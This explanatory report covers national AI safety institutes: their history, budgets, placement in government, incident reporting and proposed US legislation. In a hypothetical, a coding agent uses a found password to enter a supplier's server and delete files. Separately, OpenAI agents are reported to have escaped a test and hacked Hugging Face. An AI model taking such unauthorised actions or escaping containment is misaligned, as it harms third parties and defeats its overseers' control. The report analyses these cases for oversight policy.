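# How national AI safety institutes should be organised and how they share risk information

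## What national AI safety institutes are and how they began

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models, studies their risks and advises ministers on what to do about them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about ten governments now have one or something close to it. Most are small units inside a larger department or agency. With one big exception, in Brussels, they have no power to make a company do anything, so most of what they learn about unreleased models depends on what developers agree to show them.

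The institutes' names vary and keep changing. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American institute has had three names. "AI safety institute" is still the general term for all of them.

### The problem they answer

The firms that build AI models know far more about them than governments do. A developer can monitor a model during training, run it without safeguards, read the logs of its mistakes and use new versions months before release. A ministry first sees the model when it is released, along with whatever the developer chooses to publish about it. If the model can help someone break into a power company's network, the ministry may well learn this only after the company has been attacked.

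It is hard to say how wide this gap is, but the UK AI Security Institute's list of its assets gives some idea of what closing it takes. As well as £66 million a year and a claim on the state's supercomputers, the institute lists pre-release access to leading models and "privileged access" to how companies develop them. The money and the computers would be much less useful without that access.

Developers don't fully understand their models either. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments signed a declaration on AI risk stating that the capabilities of the most advanced models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). An institute therefore has to get hold of what firms already know and find out some things that nobody knows yet.

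The models in question are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The declaration defines them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and it also covers some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one in 2026, and an institute's remit changes with the technology without anyone amending it.

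The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their makers' servers. Its home page reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Ministers can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long a dangerous skill is available only with a company's safeguards before anyone can have it without them.

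Other evaluations measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting something harmful, such as making a pathogen. The method is still unsettled, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, is taking public comments on a draft guide to it until February 2027.

### From a British taskforce to ten governments

The idea of a national AI safety institute is usually credited to Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to bring together its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute the same month and put it inside NIST. Japan, which had led the G7's Hiroshima Process talks on AI governance in 2023, followed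 in February 2024.

Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave, and their description of what the three had in common is still the best short definition of the model. Each was a technical body within government, responsible for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy as a whole, and none had regulatory powers. Their main work was evaluations, but they also did research, helped to write standards and acted as a go-between for governments, companies and scientists. The institutes also advise governments, sometimes at the highest level. At the end of November 2026, the UK institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent the prime minister their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

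The later bodies follow this model less closely. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, has a safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models, but it is primarily a regulator under the EU's AI Act. In April 2024, Canada promised C$50 million for an institute. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. France built an evaluation centre but emphasised innovation more than Britain had. South Korea opened an institute inside a state electronics research institute in November 2024, and India announced one under its technology ministry in January 2025. Araujo and colleagues note that health, education and agriculture were as prominent as safety in the Indian debate that preceded the announcement. China has an AI Safety Network of research organisations, but in 2024 the same researchers found little government involvement in it.

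Australia's institute came last, in November 2025. The personal blog hey.paris points out that Britain and the United States have frontier developers on their own soil and can ask to test a model before release, whereas Australia imports its models. An Australian institute that tests a system already on sale around the world is therefore mostly documenting a risk, and the same applies to most of the newer institutes. It could still do useful work on local uses, or join a shared programme through the international network to which most of these bodies belong, but the British taskforce was set up to do a different job.

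| Body | Founded | Host | Latest budget | Can it compel firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year planned to 2029/30; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | No |
| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10m a year (2026) | No |
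| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Unclear (2024) | No |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m to set up (2024) | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Announced April 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m in total (2024) | No |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2022; safety institute since May 2024 | Designated by the Infocomm Media Development Authority | $37m to set up (2022) | No |
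| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m in total (2025) | No |

Only the British and American rows are up to date. The budgets for Japan, the EU, Canada and Singapore come from the October 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues, and the Australian figure comes from the blog's report of the minister's announcement, so they are better read as starting money than as current spending. Such figures can go out of date quickly. The survey listed £100 million until 2030 for the UK institute, but a year later DSIT (2025), the science department that hosts the institute, planned £240 million for the four years from 2026/27 alone and described that as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury then added the £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

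Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US center for fiscal 2026, the same sum the survey had found two years earlier. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks appropriators for more, compares this with the $1.85 billion that NIST received as a whole. The center's share is about half of one per cent. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), estimates that the center gets roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, although most frontier developers are in the United States. Members of Congress disagree about whether it should get more.

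### New names, and what changed with them

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* narrowed the remit to risks that affect national security and crime, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. It ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. But the minister, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. There is some support for this claim of continuity, since the institute still lists safety research on whether AI systems behave as intended and how to control them if they do not.

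The American change of June 2025 went further. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. The center's new tasks included serving as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, looking for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems, and guarding American firms against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

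Critics, including one writing on hey.paris, took this to mean that the center now exists mainly to help products reach the market faster. That claim is overstated based on the task list alone, which still explicitly includes testing for dangerous capabilities. But when NIST (2026) briefed its advisers in March on the center's five focus areas, the first three were the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. The last two were secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

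The center got its third name in autumn 2026, and little else seems to have changed. Croxton (2026) explains in *'Super Intelligence'* that by September President Trump was trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". An executive order soon had federal agencies rewriting their documents, and Dinner (2026) describes the rush to do so at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. CAISI became CAISSI, presumably for the same reason. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center may be renamed again. Roll Call reported that the bill a House committee approved in June 2026 calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and would give it a basis in law for the first time.

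### Sharing, reporting and responding

An institute has to share what it knows about a risk with people who can use the information, and has to hear from them in turn. This involves three different activities, and governments that confuse them tend to design all three badly. The clearest account of these activities comes from industry, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

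The Forum defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions and is usually voluntary, and no specific incident has to prompt it. It depends on trust, and participants stop sharing when they fear that what they disclose will bring a penalty or help a competitor. The Forum's members have shared information with one another under a March 2025 agreement, which covers flaws in models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe any.

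Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. Information goes one way, usually from a company to a government, and usually because a law or an agreement requires it. How well this works depends heavily on how a qualifying event is defined. If the definition is too broad, the authority gets more reports than it can handle, and if it is vague, companies interpret it differently and nobody can compare the results.

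Incident response means containing an event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The affected company mostly does this itself, in real time, with outside help if it needs it. The Forum points out that being able to receive reports does not make an office able to act on them, which any government writing a reporting law should take into account.

In a hypothetical case, a firm is testing an unreleased coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own. Late on a Friday, someone asks it to repair a program that keeps crashing. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old log file, uses it to enter the supplier's server and deletes files there to free up space. Nobody told it to do this, and its instructions restricted it to the firm's own machines. When an alarm goes off, the night engineer begins the incident response by shutting the agent down, getting the supplier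 to change the password and copying the logs before anything overwrites them. The two companies complete the response over the weekend by restoring the files from a backup.

On Monday the firm's lawyers decide that the event meets the legal threshold. They send the authority an incident report covering what happened, when, on whose systems, and what the firm does not yet know. This report may be all the government ever hears about the event. Information sharing happens three weeks later, when the firm's safety team tells its counterparts at other developers and the national AI safety institute that an agent under pressure to finish a repair may go looking for passwords, and describes the monitoring rule that caught this one. The same warning from a rival a month earlier would have been even more useful.

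If the password had expired and the agent had got nowhere, the event would have been a near miss, meaning it did no damage but easily could have. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues, fairly, that companies will say less in a sharing forum if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. But its members are also the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a high reporting threshold. The three definitions work well enough wherever a government sets that threshold.

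Most institutes have no formal role in the first two steps. They do not run the company's response, and the authority that receives the notice is often another agency. But an institute that hears about the agent and the password can set the same trap for every other developer's agent it has access to, which neither the firm nor a regulator without a laboratory can do.

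## Deciding what the institute does and where it sits in government

A government founding an AI safety institute has to choose its functions and which part of government will host it. Each choice affects the other, because the host's existing work influences what the institute does. An institute inside a standards agency will tend to write standards, and one inside an intelligence agency will tend to keep its findings secret. It makes sense to choose the functions first, and then the host least likely to interfere with them.

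### The functions on offer

An institute can evaluate models, do research, write standards, advise ministers, collect incident reports, warn others about risks and enforce rules. Neither Araujo and colleagues nor Variengien and Martinet (2024) in *AI Safety Institutes* list enforcement among an institute's main functions, although the EU's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces rules.

An institute can easily combine evaluation and research, because the same people do both on the same computers and testing a frontier model is not yet routine enough for a government to hand over to technicians. The institute can also advise ministers. A minister who wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen should hear it from whoever ran the test. Variengien and Martinet point out that only a government body can run some of these tests, because they involve sensitive national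 security material.

Setting standards suits an institute less well than testing models. Good tests turn into benchmarks and benchmarks into standards, so the people who wrote the test are obvious candidates to write the standard. But they then have a stake in the standard being right. If their definition of a safe model is wrong, they may be slow to believe the evidence, which will probably turn up in their own evaluations.

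Incident reports and warnings both improve evaluation, because testers learn from the reports what to look for and the warnings put their results to use. But firms describe their mistakes more freely to an office that keeps them confidential, and an office that issues warnings has to disclose some of what it learns. An institute can probably both collect reports and issue warnings if it tells firms in advance which details it will pass on.

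Enforcement conflicts with nearly everything else on the list, and whether to include it anyway is the main dispute about these bodies.

Governments also have their institutes promote the industry, a function that few lists include. The US center tests American models and also guards American firms against regulation abroad. Britain has a milder version of this conflict. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, has been responsible both for the UK institute and for getting the civil service to adopt AI, so a bad test result could now embarrass the institute's own department.

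### Five places to put it

The existing bodies sit in five kinds of place. The ratings below are rough, and those for the EU and Japan are based mostly on descriptions from 2024.

| Placement | Secrets and talent | Trust of firms | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate of a ministry (UK until July 2026) | Good on both | High, but firms can withdraw | Depends on the minister | Good |
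| Unit of a standards agency (US) | Small staff; borrows secrets from other agencies | High by tradition | Good by custom, poor in 2026 | Good by custom, worse in 2026 |
| Unit of a regulator (EU AI Office) | Few secrets; talent hard to find | Matters less, because the law gives access | Strong towards firms | Formal procedures |
| Shared among ministries (Japan) | Borrows both | Probably high, with little at stake | No single ministry in control | Fair |
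| Security agency (the NSA's centre) | Best secrets; strong cyber staff | Good with defence contractors, doubtful elsewhere | Tied to the intelligence services | Low |

The UK institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Andy Burnham broke up the department in his first week as prime minister. The institute and AI strategy both moved to the Cabinet Office under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

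The institute had done well inside a ministry, especially in hiring. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), counted over a hundred technical experts there. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that it attracted top people while paying less than the private sector, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Araujo and colleagues think being inside government may also have helped it get sensitive information from other agencies.

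The new host offers the institute more influence but, so far, less stability. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, says the Government Digital Service modernised public services quickly while the Cabinet Office backed it and strong-armed reluctant departments. An institute that wants other departments to act on its findings could benefit from the same backing. But Ball describes AI policy as scattered across government, and quotes a consultant who had given up on getting any work done before September or October. At the end of November, the web page carrying the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to the prime minister still listed the institute under the abolished department.

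There is no sign yet that the move has made the institute less open. Its directors published that letter, and in October it appeared before the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four developers, then the institute and senior officials.

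NIST ought to be a good home for a tester because it is not a regulator, companies are used to working with it on standards, and it has long published drafts for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, invites comments on a draft from the center.

Little more than custom protected the center's independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account from The Information, a news site. In about April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to co-manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who directs the science and technology policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross.

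In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center's staff were reporting to the White House, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. The center has not stopped publishing entirely, since its draft on uplift came out two weeks later. But that draft is a guide to method, which is safer to publish than a finding about a named company's model. None of these changes required amending a law or abolishing a department, and the center is still formally part of NIST.

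The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office access that it would otherwise have to earn, but skilled staff and secret information are harder for the Office to get. Araujo and colleagues doubted in 2024 that it would do frontier evaluation except in partnership with the British and Americans. The European Commission has no national intelligence service, so it depends on member states for much of its secret information. Variengien and Martinet expected institutes with different legal mandates to struggle to share information. For example, a British tester might well hesitate to send a confidential result to an office that could fine the company concerned.

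Japan created its institute under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which includes several ministers, and placed it in an information technology agency under the economy ministry. The institute gathers information from industry and academia, examines evaluation methods and drafts standards. According to Araujo and colleagues, it planned to use other institutes' research rather than do its own. Shared control suits a hub like this because no single ministry can easily turn it to its own purposes, but there is a risk that no ministry will defend its interests.

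In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like*, written after Canada announced its institute in 2024, Sarah Rosa makes a related case for working across departments. Canadian departments hold large amounts of data but find it extremely difficult to share, so an institute inside one department may never get access to the others' data. Rosa suggests a special agreement between departments to get around this. A government could use such an agreement with any of the five placements.

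The fifth option is to place the institute in a security agency. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which it lists under the collaboration centre that also serves defence contractors. No other host has better access to secrets, and the NSA also employs professional hackers. In October 2026 it joined the US center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing advice on AI agents that get around their restrictions during testing. It can therefore work in public, but outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. A developer with foreign customers may also prefer not to give unreleased models to an agency that spies on foreigners.

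Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) with Kat Duffy. They warn that a testing body that handles secrets badly may turn into an outlying branch of the intelligence services without their protections. They also warn that a body that avoids secrets will leave dangerous capabilities unexamined, and an adversary may find them first. They add that any body with access to every developer's unreleased models will be a prime target for spies, which is true wherever it sits in government.

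### Whether the tester should also regulate

The first reason to keep enforcement out of the institute is that firms will be more candid with a body that can't punish them. If the institute could fine the firm whose coding agent used a supplier's password, the safety team's message about the episode would go to the lawyers before it went to the institute. The lawyers would probably take out the part about the monitoring rule, because the date of the rule shows what the firm knew and when. The message would still be accurate, but it would contain very little that another developer could use.

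Regulatory powers can also slow an institute down. Araujo and colleagues argue that the first institutes benefited from being small, expert and free of complicated procedure, and that staying out of regulation helped to keep them that way. A body that can take a product off the market has to give notice, hear appeals and keep records that will stand up in court, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it finishes.

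Enforcement also strains the science. The three Council on Foreign Relations writers say that frontier assessment has no settled science. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks, testers leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate issued at one moment doesn't hold for a system that keeps changing. A researcher can publish a shaky result and state the doubts about it, but a regulator who means to use that result to fine somebody needs the doubts to be small, and may come to prefer tests that are easy to defend over tests that find problems.

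Their own proposal for overseeing frontier AI splits the work three ways, because they do not want one organisation or one source of money behind all of it. One body would define "safe" and "tested" without any industry money. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and the evaluators would be separate from both.

Rosa takes the opposing view that an institute meant to do more than convey findings needs more authority than a single department can give it. Rosa's options for Canada include powers to compel access to models and to block the release of those that fail. As evidence, Rosa noted that the UK institute's voluntary approach had won very limited buy-in from companies. That complaint was reasonable in 2024 but is weak now that the UK institute routinely sees leading models before release.

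In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to hold new models back from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take access for granted. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. More goodwill could secure access and disclosure, but action is harder to secure because a company can still release a model after an institute has told it the model is dangerous.

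Narayan cites an older precedent, the British factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them. The state then appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan uses the example to praise expert institutions in general, but it also supports joining the two roles, because the inspectors who saw conditions inside the mills could also act on them.

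In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for developers to submit models to a new American standards body up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The body would be based on FINRA, through which American brokers pay for their own supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations writers see an obvious danger in companies funding their own evaluators, and compare such evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that lost the public's trust in 2008.

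Many who want tougher powers do not ask for the institute to hold them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with research institutions informing the decision. Both positions are compatible with an institute that only tests and advises, alongside a much stronger regulator.

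A legal power also might not have helped much in September. The same committee concedes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. If the British government had ordered a company to hand over a model while the American government was asking it not to, the company would probably have refused. Britain could make a real threat to keep untested models off its own market, but carrying it out would deny British users those models.

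This evidence suggests that the institute should examine models and a separate body should decide how to act on the results. The institute could have its own legal right to access models, or a regulator could demand access on its behalf. Firms would still have a reason to cooperate, because they could face penalties. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies opened their models to the first institutes partly because they expected stronger measures if they refused.

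A separate institute's weak point is the handover of findings to the regulator. If the regulator ignores them, a joint body would have been better. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the regulator to answer each serious finding by a deadline, in public where secrecy allows. Such a law would not reduce pressure from ministers, though. The White House has intervened at the US center even though the center has never had regulatory powers.

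### The criticisms of 2024 after the events of 2026

Critics complained early on that the institutes focused too narrowly, duplicated other bodies and were too close to industry. Araujo and colleagues collected these complaints in 2024, along with some possible replies.

Critics objected to the institutes' focus for opposing reasons. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that developers could game the tests, that the tests covered bias and fairness poorly, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in actual use. Other critics, especially American interest groups, thought that the attention to safety would hurt innovation. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes publish their priorities and the reasons for them.

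After 2026 the choice to concentrate on frontier models looks right, but the institutes may have focused too narrowly on one stage of a model's development, which was not the narrowness critics had in mind. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, describes how several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This is close to what the institutes exist to catch, but an institute that examines a model only when it is ready for release would have been too late, because the agents got out during testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee now lists controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in British arrangements.

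New institutes risked duplicating the work of international standards organisations, which already had expertise and legitimacy, and of one another, since each looked likely to run the same general evaluations. Araujo and colleagues replied that the new bodies could move faster, that countries could specialise, and that some redundancy is a useful extra safeguard. Shared tools have helped a little, as several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Specialisation is still mostly a proposal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to do more on verification, on tracing what AI agents do and on helping private testing firms become trustworthy, without becoming a research funder or running AI projects for the rest of government.

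The worse overlap in 2026 was inside governments. By October, the center, the NSA's centre, CISA and two White House offices all had roles in AI security in the United States. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump announced another body that month after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Reuters reported that a White House official cited coordination problems when explaining the staff moves to The Information. The benefit of having several sets of managers is less clear than that of having several testers, who can catch one another's mistakes.

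The complaint that institutes are too close to industry is the hardest to judge. One version is that officials who depend on companies' goodwill will go easy on them. Araujo and colleagues answered that institutes should be transparent and leave enforcement to others. The UK institute is not known to have softened a finding, though outsiders would have trouble telling if it had. The closest known controversy involves a different body, ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In her letter, Onwurah objects that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as ARIA's chair. His case does show that a small group of people moves between these jobs, and the institute recruits from the same companies it tests.

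The other version of the argument is that friendly voluntary agreements make a government less willing to legislate. Britain still has no statute on frontier AI three years after the institute opened, but Parliament, at least, still seems to want one. Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026, and the second drew on both what the institute had made possible and what it could not do.

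### From safety to security

The British government used to define AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate" (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). "Security" sounds much narrower because it usually means protection against an adversary, such as a hacker, a terrorist or a hostile state. Read strictly, it would exclude accidents.

In practice, government work on AI security still includes accidents in which software behaves like an intruder, even at an intelligence agency. The NSA's October guidance covers agents that take significant actions outside their user's intent, which can happen without an attacker. The UK institute also kept its research on controlling AI systems after it changed its name.

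The security remit mostly leaves out harm from systems that nobody has hacked and that may be working much as their owners intended. For example, an employer's screening tool may mark down women, or an agency may refuse someone a benefit based on a model's output and be unable to explain why. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) puts equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy first among its risks. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add jobs and inequality, and warn that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

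There is still a decent case for the institute's narrower remit. A hundred or so experts cannot cover everything, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri already worry about overstretching them. Britain has separate laws and enforcement bodies for discrimination and data protection. Studying a biased screening tool requires access to its users and results, but rarely a secret laboratory or an unreleased model.

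But this works only if other regulators take on the subjects the institute has dropped. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes gaps in protection, uncertain liability and fragmented regulation, which suggests that British regulators do not do this reliably, if at all. A government that narrows an institute's remit should say which body is taking on each subject it removes, and check that the body has agreed. It should also expect the institute to become somewhat less open, since security findings are easier to classify. Variengien and Martinet expected institutes whose mandates concentrate on national security to find it harder to share information across borders.

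### Matching a placement to a country

In countries where frontier developers have their laboratories, voluntary access is valuable, and the institute should stay out of enforcement so that developers remain candid with it. A country without such laboratories has less of this cooperation to lose. If it also has an AI law, it could reasonably put its testers alongside the officials who can demand documents, particularly if its market is too big for developers to skip. Britain falls between these cases, with Google DeepMind in London and most of the other leading firms abroad.

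A strong cybersecurity agency already has security-cleared staff and secure rooms, which take years to put in place. In a country with frontier AI firms, the agency should lend these to the institute but not own it, because of doubts about whether the agency would be trusted and open enough. Those doubts matter less in a country without frontier firms, where a separate institute may not be worth the cost.

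| Hosts frontier firms? | Strong cybersecurity agency? | AI law? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | An institute under a central ministry or standards agency, with a legal right to publish and a small cleared team at the cybersecurity agency |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same institute, separate from the regulator, which demands models and documents on its behalf |
| Yes | No | Either | An institute under a central ministry, with its own cleared team and secure rooms; separate from any regulator |
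| No | Either | Yes | A unit of the regulator, with a chief scientist who can publish results without the enforcers' approval |
| No | Yes | No | A unit in the civilian part of the cybersecurity agency, testing local uses of AI and passing on other institutes' findings |
| No | No | No | An existing research or standards body, as in Singapore, relying on partners for frontier evaluations |

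## Giving the institute a legal basis, money and staff

The British and American governments set up their institutes by announcement, without first passing a law. This was quick, but a later minister can close, rename or redirect such a body just as quickly. A statute makes that harder and can also grant spending and hiring powers that a minister may not have.

### What a statute adds

An institute created by statute lasts until the legislature repeals the law or the law expires. The law also lists the institute's duties. If these include testing for biological risks, a minister who wants the testing to stop has to ask the legislature to amend the law or openly disregard it. A statute can also require the institute to report to the legislature at fixed times, even when ministers would prefer that it didn't.

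A testing body may need hiring powers more than anything else. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the posts that the US center wants to fill. A senior specialist in offensive hacking would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year, depending on grade, as would every scientist and engineer on the list. A legislature can waive civil service pay scales, which a minister usually can't do.

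The blog hey.paris argues that the American institute "collapsed because it existed at executive discretion", and that Australia should put its own institute into law. The 2025 change to the American institute's name and tasks showed that it did depend on executive discretion, but "collapsed" is too strong, since it still tests models.

The main argument against a statute is that it fixes an institute's tasks in a field that changes monthly. If Britain had passed a law in 2023, it might have committed its institute to that year's concerns, and parliaments are slow to return to a subject they have just dealt with. H.R. 9363, the bill that would give the US center a legal basis, has this problem on a small scale. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, names seven kinds of threat for the center to work on, such as tampering,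 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and supply chain attacks. Most of these are things people do to a model, but in July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own.

The bill is flexible, though. Its list of threats is only illustrative, and the committee added work on AI agents and on AI that does AI research before approving the bill. The center would have 180 days to define which AI systems the law covers, in coordination with intelligence and cybersecurity officials, and could update the definition later. The director could also take any other action needed to measure risks, help companies and agencies exchange information, or keep the United States ahead in AI. The objection is a good reason to write the tasks broadly, but it hardly justifies having no law.

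### The bill to put the US center into law

Obernolte, Foushee and colleagues (2026) introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. The bill does not seem to have advanced since, as the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee vote as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

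The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress provides the money in separate appropriations laws. For 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million for the center, with no minimum, although the agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research as a whole.

Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needs. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

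The administration has asked for more than the $20 million the bill would authorise. NIST wants to add $16 million to the center's existing $11 million in 2027, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the total at $28 million. Appropriators can exceed an authorisation, but the bill's lower figure gives them a reason not to. The administration's request would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, and the House's version was slightly lower still, so any increase for the center would probably come out of funding for NIST's other scientists.

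The committee also put off deciding how many experts could be hired on special terms. The bill would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the Vice President. The secretary could hire any number of other staff on ordinary terms. Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15, then withdrew that amendment too because the right number was unclear. The case for a cap is presumably cost, and perhaps fairness to NIST scientists who would earn far less.

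The bill would do more for the center's survival than for its independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. So even if the bill had been law in 2026, the White House could have taken over the center's management much as it did, and the center could still have stopped publishing its research. But the secretary would have had to report every year to two committees of Congress on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, which would have given members a regular occasion to ask what was happening at the center. The bill would also let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

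Even the center's permanence would be limited, because the law would expire after five years. If it passed early in 2027, the center would lose its legal basis early in 2032, partway through the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. An expiry date makes Congress review the center, which helps deal with outdated tasks, but it also gives good recruits a reason to hesitate.

### Rival plans in Congress

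H.R. 9363 would give the center no regulatory power. Obernolte has also published a much more ambitious discussion draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). One of its many sections would put the center into law. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers would have to publish safety reports before releasing frontier models and report accidents to the center. The center would license private auditors to inspect developers, and developers would face a penalty of $1 million for each violation.

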